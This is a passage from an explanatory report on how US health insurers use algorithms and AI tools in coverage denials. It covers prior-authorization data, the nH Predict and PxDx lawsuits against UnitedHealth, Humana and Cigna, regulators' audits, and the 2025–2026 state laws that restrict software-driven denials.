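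The guidance recommends but does not require the figures that would help most. *Seeking clarity in prior authorization data from insurers* (Southwick, 2026) quotes CMS as saying "We highly recommend reporting both counts and percentages". The AMA also wants CMS to require a standard template and to define prior authorization by how it works, so that insurers cannot avoid reporting a requirement by calling it "advance notice".

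Better data may come from states and from CMS. KFF says Washington and Massachusetts already publish more detailed figures, including by type of service. CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect such data from Medicare Advantage plans and expects to require it from 2027, though KFF thinks the results are several years away. In July 2026, a House committee approved a bill to reform prior authorization in Medicare Advantage and monitor it more closely.

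### Predicting which denials would fail on appeal

Regulators could also use past appeals to look for mistakes in unchallenged denials. In *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus*, Gartner (2025) trained language models to predict whether an independent reviewer would overturn a denial. The models receive a short description of the case, with the type of insurance and the state if known. They choose among three answers: the reviewer will overturn at least part of the denial, the reviewer will uphold it, or the description is too vague to tell.

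The training cases came from three public databases of independent appeals in New York and California. The case summaries often reveal the result, such as by explaining why the reviewer sided with the patient. A model trained on the full text could learn to rely on that explanation, and would then be useless for a new case, which doesn't have one. Gartner therefore marked the passages that contain only what a patient would know before appealing, so that similar passages could be extracted from other summaries.

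Some descriptions of denials have too little detail to predict whether reviewers would overturn them. "My hospital stay was denied" could describe a good decision or a bad one. Other descriptions are informative even without the patient's records. In California's state-regulated commercial plans, for instance, reviewers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials of Harvoni, a drug for hepatitis C.

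Gartner compares such a prediction to a rain forecast, which is a good reason to take an umbrella but not to bet one's life. Patients could use it to decide whether an appeal is worth the effort. A regulator could run it on an insurer's unappealed denials and send the most doubtful ones to physicians for review. This would find more mistakes for the same money than reviewing a random sample.

The method shares the main weakness of appeal statistics, because the model is trained only on cases that people appealed. If patients with weak cases rarely appeal, the training data includes few such cases, and the model may overestimate how many of the denials that weren't appealed would be overturned. A regulator would also need to check a random sample of denials before treating the predictions as an error rate. The models predict what a reviewer will decide, so they don't show why the insurer denied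 the care.

Gartner argues that regulators want independent reviewers to overturn few denials, because a low number suggests that insurers and reviewers apply the rules the same way. One of Medicare's star ratings reflects that goal. But an insurer can also keep the number low by reversing weak denials as soon as patients appeal, before an independent reviewer sees them. The measure would then improve without any change in the initial decisions, which are the only ones most patients receive.

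### Whether anyone examined the software

Of these checks, only the case-review audits directly established that particular denials were wrong and estimated how common such errors were. HHS OIG's appeal figures are strong evidence that insurers wrongly denied some nursing stays, but neither those figures nor the published rates identify which denials were wrong.

Auditors found software faults only in claims systems that followed fixed instructions. None of the audits tested a prediction model or compared decisions made with and without one. HHS OIG's 2026 reports identify the contractor that handled a request, but a contractor's denial rate combines the effects of its staff, instructions and software.

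The 2022 audit came close to comparing stated reasons with causes in a few cases. One insurer refused to pay for a prostate cancer patient's radiation therapy because it had no prior authorization on file for the date of treatment. After the provider sent a screenshot of the authorization, the insurer discovered that a programming error had made its system misread the period the authorization covered. Neither the patient nor the provider could have known about the error. Since the provider already had the authorization, the stated reason fails the change-one-factor test.

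In the walker case, by contrast, the insurer's stated reason, a five-year limit, was probably the real cause of the denial, but the limit was not part of Medicare's rules. Case-review audits are well suited to finding this kind of mistake because reviewers can compare the stated reason with the rule.

They are much less likely to detect a prediction that influenced a defensible decision. Auditors who agreed that the woman with the broken hip no longer needed daily skilled care on day 16 would count the denial as correct, even if the insurer had looked at her case that day only because of the 17-day prediction.

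In May 2026, HHS OIG announced a new case-review audit of medical records for a sample of denied requests for care after a hospital stay. The office expects to finish the series in the 2028 fiscal year. The audit should show how many unappealed denials were wrong. However, it covers requests for admission, while the dispute over nH Predict is about later requests to continue care. LeadingAge says facilities must submit two to four of these further requests per stay.

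For the 2022 audit, HHS OIG asked insurers for the denial notices and records of how they had made each decision. In a future audit, it could also ask what any software had recommended and when the reviewer saw that recommendation. Auditors could then check whether wrongful denials were more common when the software had recommended a denial or predicted a short stay.

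## How courts test the stated reason

Patients who lose their appeals can take a denial to court. In lawsuits over employer plans, judges have long compared the denial letter with the medical records and with the insurer's later arguments. The lawsuits over nH Predict and PxDx are mostly about whether the insurer broke a promise that medical staff would make the decision. The main rulings in these cases so far have not decided whether any letter gave the real reason for a denial.

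### Holding an insurer to its letter

A member of an employer plan can sue under ERISA for benefits the plan owes. The judge usually decides without a jury and relies mainly on the file the plan compiled while handling the claim. If the plan's documents give its administrator discretion, as many do, the judge asks only whether the decision was reasonable. The reasons the plan gave the patient then largely determine what the judge reviews.

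In *Booton v. Lockheed Medical Benefit Plan* (1997), an administrator refused to pay for dental treatment without explaining why or getting the information it needed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was an abuse of discretion. It read ERISA's notice rules as calling for a "meaningful dialogue", in which the plan states its reason in reasonably clear language and asks for any missing information.

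That dialogue fails if the plan changes its reason after the patient sues. In *Harlick v. Blue Shield of California* (2012), the insurer had told a woman with anorexia that her plan did not cover residential treatment. In court, it also argued that the treatment was not medically necessary. The Ninth Circuit refused to consider this argument because Blue Shield had not raised it while handling her claim, and the insurer had to pay.

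*Collier v. Lincoln Life Assurance Company of Boston* (2022) applied the same rule where the trial judge did not have to defer to the plan. Vicki Collier claimed disability benefits for chronic pain. Lincoln argued for the first time in court that she was not credible and lacked objective medical evidence, and the judge adopted both grounds. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back because Lincoln had never given her those reasons.

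The rule matters because patients collect evidence to answer the reason they were given. Suppose the woman with the broken hip had employer coverage, and her letter said only that she could walk fifty feet. Her therapist would write about her walking. If the insurer could argue a year later that therapy had stopped helping her, she would usually be unable to add new evidence to the file.

A plan can cause the same problem by changing its reason in the last internal appeal, as Cigna did with Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test. In *Abatie v. Alta Health & Life Insurance* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that giving a new reason at that stage deprives the patient of a fair review, and that the judge may then accept evidence from outside the file.

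### Answering the treating doctor

Federal regulations do not make health plans explain why they disagreed with the patient's own doctor, but some courts have come close to requiring it. In *Black & Decker Disability Plan v. Nord* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a plan need not give a treating doctor's opinion special weight, but it also said that a plan may not arbitrarily refuse to credit that opinion.

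In *D.K. v. United Behavioral Health* (2023), United had paid for the first months of a teenage girl's residential mental health treatment and then stopped, although the professionals treating her had recommended a long stay. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado, Utah and four other states, ruled for her family because United's reviewers had not engaged with those recommendations and their denial letters gave conclusions without tying them to her medical records.

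United argued that its internal notes contained more of its reasoning. The court looked only at the letters, because the family could not have responded to notes it had not seen. An insurer in those states therefore gains little in court from a careful analysis it does not disclose.

In *Dwyer v. United Healthcare* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, compared an insurer's letters about a girl with anorexia to her medical records. It found that the records did not support the denial. A court can test a stated reason this way without knowing who or what first proposed the denial.

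### Courts that require less

Other appeals courts have demanded less of the denial letter. In *Gallo v. Amoco* (1996), a case that did not concern health care, the Seventh Circuit ruled that an administrator has to tell the claimant why it refused the benefit, but does not have to explain why that is a good reason. The court also allowed the administrator to say more when defending the decision in court than it had told the claimant.

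The First Circuit held in *Terry v. Bayer* (1998) that a defective notice helps a claimant only if the defect harmed their case. A patient who knew the real dispute and sent the right evidence anyway would gain nothing by showing that the letter was vague. This rule keeps a clerical error from entitling claimants to benefits they aren't otherwise owed, but it also reduces the consequences of writing poor letters.

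A patient who proves that the letter was inadequate may still not get the money. In *David P. v. United Healthcare* (2023), decided a few months after *D.K.*, the Tenth Circuit again found United's denials arbitrary, but this time it returned the claims to United for another decision instead of ordering payment. The insurer can then deny the claims again and give a better reason.

### Specific reasons and long lists

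When a court limits insurers to the reasons in their denial letters, insurers have a motive to be specific. A letter that names a criterion, cites the record and addresses the treating doctor's opinion is easier to defend than one that gives only "not medically necessary" as the reason.

The same rule gives insurers a motive to list every ground they might later need. A letter could tell a patient that the service is not medically necessary, is experimental, falls under an exclusion and lacked prior authorization. Each ground could be correct, but the patient has to answer all of them without knowing which one mattered. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau recognizes a similar problem in lending, where it says notices need no more than four reasons. Language models also make long lists easier to produce, because a model could compare a patient's record with every criterion in a policy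 and write a paragraph about each one the patient seems not to meet.

These court decisions require an insurer to give its reason before it is sued and to support that reason with the record, but they do not require the reason to have caused the denial. Suppose a physician ended the woman's coverage because day 17 was near, and a colleague added the sentence about the walker before the letter went out. A court would accept that sentence if the therapy notes supported it. It would reject the same sentence only if the insurer first offered it after she sued.

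### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their complaint describes Gene Lokken, 91, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. It alleges that UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing facility stay after 19 days of therapy, and that his family paid for his care until he died the following year. *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, a summary by the law firm AGG, quotes the central accusation that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals".

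ERISA's rules on letters do not help these patients, because they had Medicare Advantage plans. Federal Medicare law also overrides many state-law claims against such plans. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the families' claims for that reason in February 2025. He let two proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith.

Those two survived because of wording in UnitedHealthcare's own plan documents. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether any patient met Medicare's criteria. Tunheim later clarified that the contract claims cover only breaches of the plan documents' terms.

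A patient could therefore win even if every fact in her denial notice was true. If UnitedHealth shows that its physicians made the decisions, it could win despite a vague or misleading notice. The case is more about who made the decisions than about the reasons stated in the notices. The theory also depends on what an insurer chooses to promise, so a company might weaken future claims by describing the software's role in its plan documents, as far as regulators allow.

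In August 2025 UnitedHealth tried to narrow the case further by asking for a first stage of discovery limited to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' own cases. It planned to then seek a ruling in its favor before the families could examine its wider practices. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused because the facts about individual patients and about the proposed class were too closely connected.

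### The March 2026 discovery order

The families still had to fight for documents, and Elkins ruled on seven categories of them on March 9, 2026.

| Category | What UnitedHealth had to produce | What the court withheld |
|---|---|---|
| A. Policies | Policies and staff training for nursing facility claims since January 2017; documents discussing or analyzing nH Predict | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals; the broad request about accepted medical standards |
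| B. Development and use | Design goals, expected benefits, how the tool works and whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions; developers' names | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind the tool |
| C. Acquisition and finances | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings from those claims | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
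| D. Investigations | Documents on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI used for post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
| E. Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| F. Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
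| G. Staff behind the notices | Names and contact details of those involved in deciding to end coverage for 300 patients; names of staff trainers | The same details for the rest of the proposed class |

UnitedHealth had objected to producing documents from before July 2019, when it says it began using nH Predict. Elkins reasoned that the families needed earlier documents to see whether UnitedHealth's practices, incentives and denials changed after that date. She cited the Senate subcommittee's figures on denials. Those figures helped the families obtain records that might show how much nH Predict had contributed, which the figures alone could not show.

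In category A, Elkins excluded rehabilitation and long-term hospitals because a UnitedHealth witness swore that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for them, and the families had no evidence to the contrary. Patients have trouble contradicting such a statement when the insurer holds the records that might disprove it.

Because of the limits in category B, the families' experts don't have the code, data and rules they would need for the most direct technical test, which is to rerun nH Predict on a patient's case with one fact changed. Elkins agreed with UnitedHealth that this material was irrelevant to a contract claim. That is reasonable for the question before the court, since whether UnitedHealth broke its promise depends on whether the tool's prediction replaced a physician, not on whether the prediction was accurate. But without the material, the lawsuit may never establish how accurate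 the tool is.

Categories E and G are more useful for showing what influenced staff. Evaluations and disciplinary files could show whether managers enforced naviHealth's length-of-stay target. The 300 patients give lawyers a sample of decisions and the people involved in them. If the lawyers can match those decisions with the predicted discharge dates, they could check how often coverage ended close to the predicted day.

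The records from category F could show what UnitedHealth's own review board thought of the tool. Denial notices don't mention such a board, and a patient appealing the end of a nursing stay would have no reason to ask for its minutes.

Elkins gave the company 21 days to comply, but the documents took longer to arrive. In May, *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) granted a request for more time, which the families did not oppose.

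### What the families want compensation for

The families have proposed two ways to calculate damages. The first compensates patients for what the alleged breaches cost them. The second treats everyone in the proposed class as having overpaid for their plan, because they were promised decisions by medical staff and received something less valuable. This method is easier to apply to thousands of people at once because it does not require proof that any particular denial was wrong.

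UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally will not award damages for a claim that a price filed with a regulator was too high. Medicare Advantage insurers submit bids to CMS, and those bids help determine premiums. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the families objected that the company had known about their overpayment theory since 2023 and raised this defense far too late. They also wanted to investigate what UnitedHealth had told regulators.

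Elkins allowed the new defense on September 1, 2026, after a hearing, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). She gave the families until October 14 to name their experts and told both sides to propose other new deadlines. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the families until December 31 to ask for permission to sue as a class and had set December 2027 as the earliest trial date. Georgetown Law, which tracks health care lawsuits, lists another scheduling order from September 18.

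The case's slow progress has confused the public. That month a social media post presented the alleged "90% error rate" as breaking news. Potter (2026) explained that the allegation was almost three years old in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. No court has found that nH Predict has such an error rate.

### Barrows v. Humana

A similar lawsuit accuses Humana of using nH Predict to end nursing coverage too early. Patients filed it in federal court in Kentucky in December 2023, a month after the UnitedHealth case. According to the complaint, JoAnne Barrows was 86 when she injured her leg and her doctor told her to put no weight on it for six weeks. Humana allegedly decided after about two weeks to stop covering her stay.

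In spring 2025, Georgetown Law still listed the two sides as exchanging written arguments. The complaint's account of the software's role is an allegation. The Senate subcommittee found no proof that software played such a role at Humana, but it focused on requests for admission, whereas Barrows's dispute is about the end of a stay.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Patients in California sued Cigna over PxDx in July 2023, four months after ProPublica's article. By June 2024, six named plaintiffs were alleging that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, breached its duty under ERISA to follow the plans' terms, and violated California's unfair competition law.

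In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the claim for benefits (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The patients had disputed Cigna's reasons for the denials but had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the tests. Suzanne Kisting-Leung had quoted a Cigna coverage policy under which her ultrasound could be medically necessary. Drozd held that this was not enough because a coverage policy is a guideline for deciding claims, not the plan itself.

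The second claim survived because the plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because doctors signed the denials. Drozd answered that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide, even if a medical director "pushes the button". He reached this view even while assuming he should defer to Cigna's interpretation. At this stage he had to treat the patients' allegations as true, including the average of 1.2 seconds per claim, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked.

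The state claim relied on a California law that allows only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. ERISA overrides many state laws that affect employer plans, but not those that regulate insurance. Drozd decided that this law regulates insurance, partly because it prevents insurers from selling cheaper plans that leave such decisions to someone or something else. The patients had insured plans, so his reasoning may not protect workers in self-funded plans.

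The patients also argued that Cigna had violated a California duty to give true and correct reasons for a denial. This was the part of the case closest to a test of the stated reason, but Drozd did not rule on whether it supported a valid claim, because the unfair competition claim needed only one adequate theory to proceed.

### Letters as evidence of the software

Denial letters still affected who could sue. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, said in a sworn statement that every PxDx denial generated a separate letter to the patient and the provider. The letter listed the services billed, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy Cigna had applied. Kisting-Leung and two other plaintiffs had no such letters on file, so Kessel concluded that PxDx had not processed their claims.

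The three patients replied that Cigna routinely failed to disclose its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of this. Drozd accepted Kessel's account and ruled that the patients could not sue over the software. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that insurers in several cases have denied that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims, and that proving otherwise can be difficult.

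Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had the opposite problem. He received a letter in 2016 indicating that PxDx had reviewed a claim, but said he learned what this meant only from ProPublica's 2023 article. His legal claim for benefits missed his plan's three-year limit, and his state claim missed a four-year deadline. His claim over Cigna's duty to follow the plan survived because that deadline depends partly on when he actually knew of the violation, and the letter's mention of PxDx did not prove that he knew.

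Naming the software in a letter can therefore protect the insurer more than it helps the patient. Rentsch's letter started to count against him years before he understood it. A useful disclosure would have stated that the program compared two codes and that the doctor might sign without opening his file.

Kessel's description also complicates the criticism of Cigna's letters. If they listed the codes and the policy, a doctor's office could have worked out that the codes did not match, which the patients themselves say caused the denial. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing that sets out each side's position, Cigna argues that the letters gave the specific reasons the patients claim were missing. A letter with accurate codes could still leave a patient believing that a doctor had considered the case.

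Cigna disputes much of the rest. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It says in the joint report that its medical directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before signing, and that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It also says they would overturn a denial if an appeal showed that the service was necessary. Few patients would benefit from this, because only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to the complaint as quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*.

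ERISA normally requires patients to appeal to the plan before they sue. In *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the patients argued that Cigna's breaches of ERISA's claims procedures excused them from appealing first. Drozd rejected the benefits claim on another ground and did not decide this question. If courts accepted the argument, patients who had never appealed could sue an insurer whose procedures broke the rules.

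### What the August 2026 dismissal changed

The lawsuit continues after the *Order of Dismissal* (2026), entered on August 13, 2026, which removed one plaintiff, Abdulhussein Abbas, and his individual claims. Both sides had agreed to this the day before, and their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) states that it does not affect the two remaining plaintiffs or the proposed class.

| Claim | Plaintiffs before the March 2025 ruling | After the ruling | After August 2026 |
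|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits wrongly denied (ERISA) | All six | None | None |
| Breach of the duty to follow the plan (ERISA) | All six | Dababneh, Rentsch, Abbas | Dababneh, Rentsch |
| Unfair competition (California) | All six | Dababneh, Abbas | Dababneh |

Abbas's departure leaves Samantha Dababneh as the only named plaintiff with the California claim. Drozd had let the patients revise the claims he dismissed, but they chose not to. They now mainly want a court order requiring Cigna to change how it handles insurance claims, along with the return of money it allegedly gained.

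In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), both sides proposed that the patients ask to sue as a class on October 29, 2026, and that the written arguments continue until March 2027. The court had set the trial for November 30, 2027. Cigna has said it will oppose a class because each test has its own coverage policy and the reasons for denial differ from claim to claim. The patients reply that they are challenging one process that Cigna applied to everyone.

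### The Connecticut cases

A second lawsuit over PxDx, *Snyder v. Cigna Group*, began in federal court in Connecticut in November 2023. It also relies on ERISA and state unfair competition law. In March 2024, Cigna asked the court to dismiss the suit, calling the news article behind it "misleading", according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). Discovery began the same month. Lawyers in the California and Connecticut cases now share document searches and question each Cigna witness once for both.

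The Connecticut Insurance Department had reviewed PxDx letters before either lawsuit. Its *Market Conduct Report of CIGNA Health Management, Inc* (2022) describes an examination of 182 files from the last five months of 2020. The examiners found four late denials, one notice without the proper appeal wording and two letters that did not direct patients to the clinical criteria. Cigna paid a fine of $8,500.

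The examiners' only recommendation specifically about PxDx letters was that Cigna move a paragraph containing a web link directly after a paragraph about another link. Their report does not cover how long doctors spent on PxDx claims or whether they opened the files. ProPublica published its article about six months after the examination ended.

The examiners were checking compliance with state rules, and their report does not give the number of PxDx files among the 182. But the report's purpose was to evaluate how Cigna reviewed claims, and the examiners knew that PxDx denials had their own type of letter. They corrected the order of the paragraphs in that letter but did not report how Cigna decided to deny those claims.

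### The Labor Department's case against UMR

Federal regulators can also sue, without waiting for patients to discover a pattern. In July 2023 the Department of Labor sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes claims for more than 2,000 self-funded employer plans. The department alleged that UMR had denied emergency room claims based on diagnosis codes alone, without considering whether a reasonable person with those symptoms would have sought emergency care. It also alleged that for about three years UMR had denied every claim for urine drug screening without judging medical necessity.

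The UMR case, which KFF described as bulk denial by simple automation, ended in a settlement that created a fund of about $20 million for patients while the private lawsuits were still in their early stages. The department had investigative powers that patients lack, and it could challenge one rule across thousands of plans. Because the case settled, no court decided whether UMR's practices were unlawful.

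### What the lawsuits have uncovered

The lawsuits have made public some facts that denial notices left out. Court filings disclose the estimates in nH Predict's report, the size of naviHealth's review staff, and the existence of UnitedHealth's AI Review Board. They also include Cigna's sworn description of its PxDx letters and the promises both companies made in their plan documents about who would make coverage decisions.

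Journalists first reported the most damaging details (the 1.2 seconds, the batches of denials and the length-of-stay targets), and the patients based their complaints on those reports. The lawsuits may have contributed most by forcing companies to hand over internal documents. Much of that material could stay out of public view, however. Georgetown Law's list of filings in the UnitedHealth case includes requests to keep documents sealed.

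The order that opened UnitedHealth's staff and oversight records came almost 28 months after the first complaint against the company, far too late for a fast appeal, which takes only days. If the Cigna trial starts on schedule, it will begin almost ten years after the company denied Rentsch's claim in February 2018.

The work also costs far more than one patient could afford to spend over a $350 blood test. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages. One person reading a page a minute would need about 17 years of full-time work to get through them, although the lawyers use software to find the relevant ones. Class actions spread this cost over many patients, which is one reason the coming decisions on whether to allow a class matter.

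No court has yet confirmed the central accusations, which are that nH Predict replaced physicians' judgment, that naviHealth punished staff for departing from the tool's predictions, and that Cigna's doctors signed denials without reviewing them. Any of these cases could settle, as UMR's did, before a judge or jury decides what caused the denials.

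## State laws that regulate the software itself

Several states have recently passed laws on how insurers may use software in coverage review. These laws cover who makes the final decision, which patient information the software must use, whom the insurer must tell about the software, how the insurer checks its accuracy, and whether regulators can inspect it. State regulators can enforce these laws without waiting for a patient to appeal or sue, but only against plans that states regulate.

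### California's SB 1120

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act took effect in January 2025, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025). The law's full text, the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), applies to insurers that use "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review medical necessity, or that hire a company that does. That wording is broad enough to cover both a prediction model and a fixed list of codes like PxDx. The law also applies to reviews before, during and after treatment.

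The insurer must ensure that the tool:

- bases its determination on the patient's medical history, the circumstances the doctor describes and other relevant facts in the record;
- does not rely solely on a group dataset;
- follows state rules on coverage criteria and does not discriminate unlawfully;
- does not "supplant health care provider decisionmaking";
- does not directly or indirectly harm the patient;
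- is open to inspection by state regulators.

The insurer must also periodically review and revise the tool to make it as accurate and reliable as possible. The insurer's written policies must disclose how it uses and oversees the tool. It must file these policies with the state, and anyone can ask to see them.

California's SB 1120 bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may make these decisions, after considering the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. California had already reserved such denials for clinicians, and the PxDx plaintiffs rely on that older rule, but the explicit ban on denials by software is new. A medical director who signed a batch of denials without opening the files would have trouble showing that they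 had considered each patient's history.

The legislature's summary of SB 1120 mentions no change to the denial letter. California requires the letter to explain the decision clearly, describe the criteria and give the clinical reasons. The doctor's copy must also include the name and direct telephone number of the clinician responsible for the decision. The doctor could call and ask whether that clinician saw a software prediction, but the insurer does not have to mention the prediction in the letter.

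California also limits when an insurer can end care that is under way. The patient's own provider must first be told of the decision and agree on a suitable care plan. If this rule covered the insurance of the woman with the broken hip, it might help her more than a sentence disclosing the 17-day prediction, because the insurer's decision alone could not stop her nursing care.

### The insurers' objection

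Three insurance trade groups opposed part of the bill. *SB 1120* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes their joint letter. The groups said insurers had used automated tools for years, did not rely on them alone, and had health professionals monitor them. They acknowledged that much of the bill resembled federal guidance.

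Their main complaint was that the bill, as they read it, required a reviewer from the same or a similar specialty as the requesting doctor. They said this was unnecessary and would raise costs. They also pointed out that patients could already take a dispute to an independent medical review, although that helps only patients who ask for one.

The bill's author argued that medical professionals who understand each patient's situation should make the final decision, because a wrongful denial can lead to serious illness or death. The California Medical Association, which sponsored the bill, warned that tools may rely on faulty, outdated or biased data. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy added that medical recommendations can change before anyone updates the software. These are good reasons to involve a clinician, but they don't show that the clinician needs the same specialty as the patient's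 doctor. The final law requires competence in the clinical issues and does not mention a matching specialty.

Legislators also narrowed the ban on discrimination. A draft from July 2024 would have prohibited discrimination on grounds that included a patient's "expected length of life" and "degree of medical dependency". That wording might have affected models that predict a patient's care from how much help they need. The final version bans only discrimination that already violates state or federal law.

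### How much the clinician has to do

Other states also require a person to make or approve denials but describe the role differently. Maryland and Nebraska prohibit insurers from denying, delaying or modifying care based solely on AI or an algorithm, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026). An insurer could argue that even a very quick sign-off by a person means the software was not the only basis.

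Arizona's HB 2175 leaves less room for that argument. Clinical staff must "individually review" each denial of prior authorization. Medical directors must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". Utah will apply almost the same standard from January 2027. But the experiments on wrong advice suggest that a reviewer can read the record and still be strongly influenced by a recommendation.

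KFF reports that Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make any denial based on medical necessity. A clinical peer is, broadly, a clinician with a background similar to the requesting doctor's, so this is close to what the insurers resisted in California. Georgia's SB 444, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a clinical peer to take part in the review and bars AI from overriding that person's judgment.

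In Alabama, the clinician must be competent to evaluate the AI's recommendation in light of the patient's circumstances, which implies that reviewers will see the recommendation. The rule might lead insurers to teach reviewers when a tool tends to be wrong, though it does not explicitly require training.

Texas legislators considered three versions of their rule:

| Version of SB 815 | What insurers could not do |
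|---|---|
| As introduced | Use an AI-based algorithm as the "sole basis" for a denial |
| Senate substitute | Use an automated system to suggest, recommend or assist in making a denial |
| Final law | Use an automated system to make a denial, "wholly or partly" |

The second version, in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, would have banned software that proposes denials for a doctor to approve. The legislature then passed the third version, which makes it less clear whether such software is allowed. If a doctor reads the file and agrees with a recommended denial, the insurer could argue that the doctor alone made the decision, and the patient could argue that the software partly made it. The House committee's description in *Bill Analysis S.B. 815* does not settle this, because it says the purpose was to stop AI from being the sole basis for a denial.

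The Texas law took effect in September 2025 and applies to plans issued or renewed from January 2026. It still allows software for administrative support and fraud detection.

### The new laws of 2026

Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists new laws in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. According to Holland & Knight (2026), Indiana also enacted one in March, bringing the total to at least eight states.

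Two of these laws deal with downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Since July 2026, Indiana has barred insurers from using AI alone to downcode a claim, without a health professional's review of the patient's record. Indiana also prohibits doctors and hospitals from using AI to submit claims unless the provider or a billing professional reviews them. From 2028, Illinois will let software flag claims for downcoding, but a person will have to make or review each decision.

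Iowa's law, in force since July 2026, lets AI conduct the first review of a prior authorization request but not serve as the sole basis for a denial. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) explains that the insurer must send a statement of the reviewer's qualifications to the doctor but need not send it to the patient.

### Rules on the patient's own history

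California, Washington, Alabama and Colorado require AI to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. The requirement prevents an insurer from giving everyone with a broken hip the same number of days of care. It would limit a tool like nH Predict less, because an insurer could say the tool also uses the patient's own history and so does not rely "solely" on group data.

The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) is stricter as written. It requires insurers to certify each year that their AI "does not rely on a group dataset to make determinations". Read literally, this could rule out any model trained on other patients' records, as most prediction models are. Legislators may have meant only that the insurer cannot substitute group averages for a patient's own facts. The state's insurance department must write rules for enforcing the law and could clarify this.

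None of these laws specifies how much weight the software must give the patient's history. A model could process every therapy note and still base its recommendation almost entirely on age and diagnosis.

### What patients learn about the software

The table compares six of the laws. "In force" is the month when each took effect or will take effect.

| Law | In force | Required in the denial notice | Other disclosure of software use |
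|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Criteria and clinical reasons; for the doctor, the reviewer's name and telephone number | In written policies, available on request |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Main reasons, clinical basis, and the criteria and review procedures used | None |
| Washington SB 5395 | June 2026 | Credentials and specialties of the clinician who oversaw the decision | Share of denials aided by AI, reported to the state |
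| Alabama SB 63 | October 2026 | Nothing new | In written policies |
| Utah SB 319 | January 2027 | Detailed explanation, with the billing codes approved and denied | To the state, network providers and all members, and on the insurer's website |
| Colorado HB 26-1139 | January 2027 | Nothing new | To state agencies |

None of the six requires the notice to state whether software played a part in that patient's denial. Texas comes closest, because an insurer must now describe its "review procedures" and where they come from. Software screening of every request before a doctor reads it is arguably part of those procedures, but the law doesn't explicitly require the insurer to mention it.

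Under the Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026), a member will learn that the insurer uses AI somewhere in its review process. The insurer could send everyone the same sentence, including members whose requests no AI processed. This notice might prompt some patients to ask questions after a denial, but it would not tell them whether AI was involved in their case.

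Washington instead requires denial notices to include information about the clinician. The legislature found that it is "not always transparent who the decision maker is" in coverage decisions. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) now lets a patient see from the notice whether, for example, a dermatologist oversaw a decision about heart surgery, though the notice does not have to name the clinician.

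Larger Washington insurers must also report the percentage of their denials that were "aided by artificial intelligence". The first reports, due by October 1, 2026, cover the previous plan year. The law does not define "aided", so one insurer might count every case in which AI summarized the records, while another counts only those in which AI recommended a denial. The percentages will be hard to compare, and they can't show how many decisions AI changed. The state must publish each insurer's total requests, approvals and denials, but the law does not expressly require it to publish the AI percentage.

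### Colorado's exemption for insurers

Colorado has a separate law on automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and insurance, but it largely exempts health insurers. From January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires companies to explain in plain language, within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, what role the technology played. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the kinds of personal data it used.

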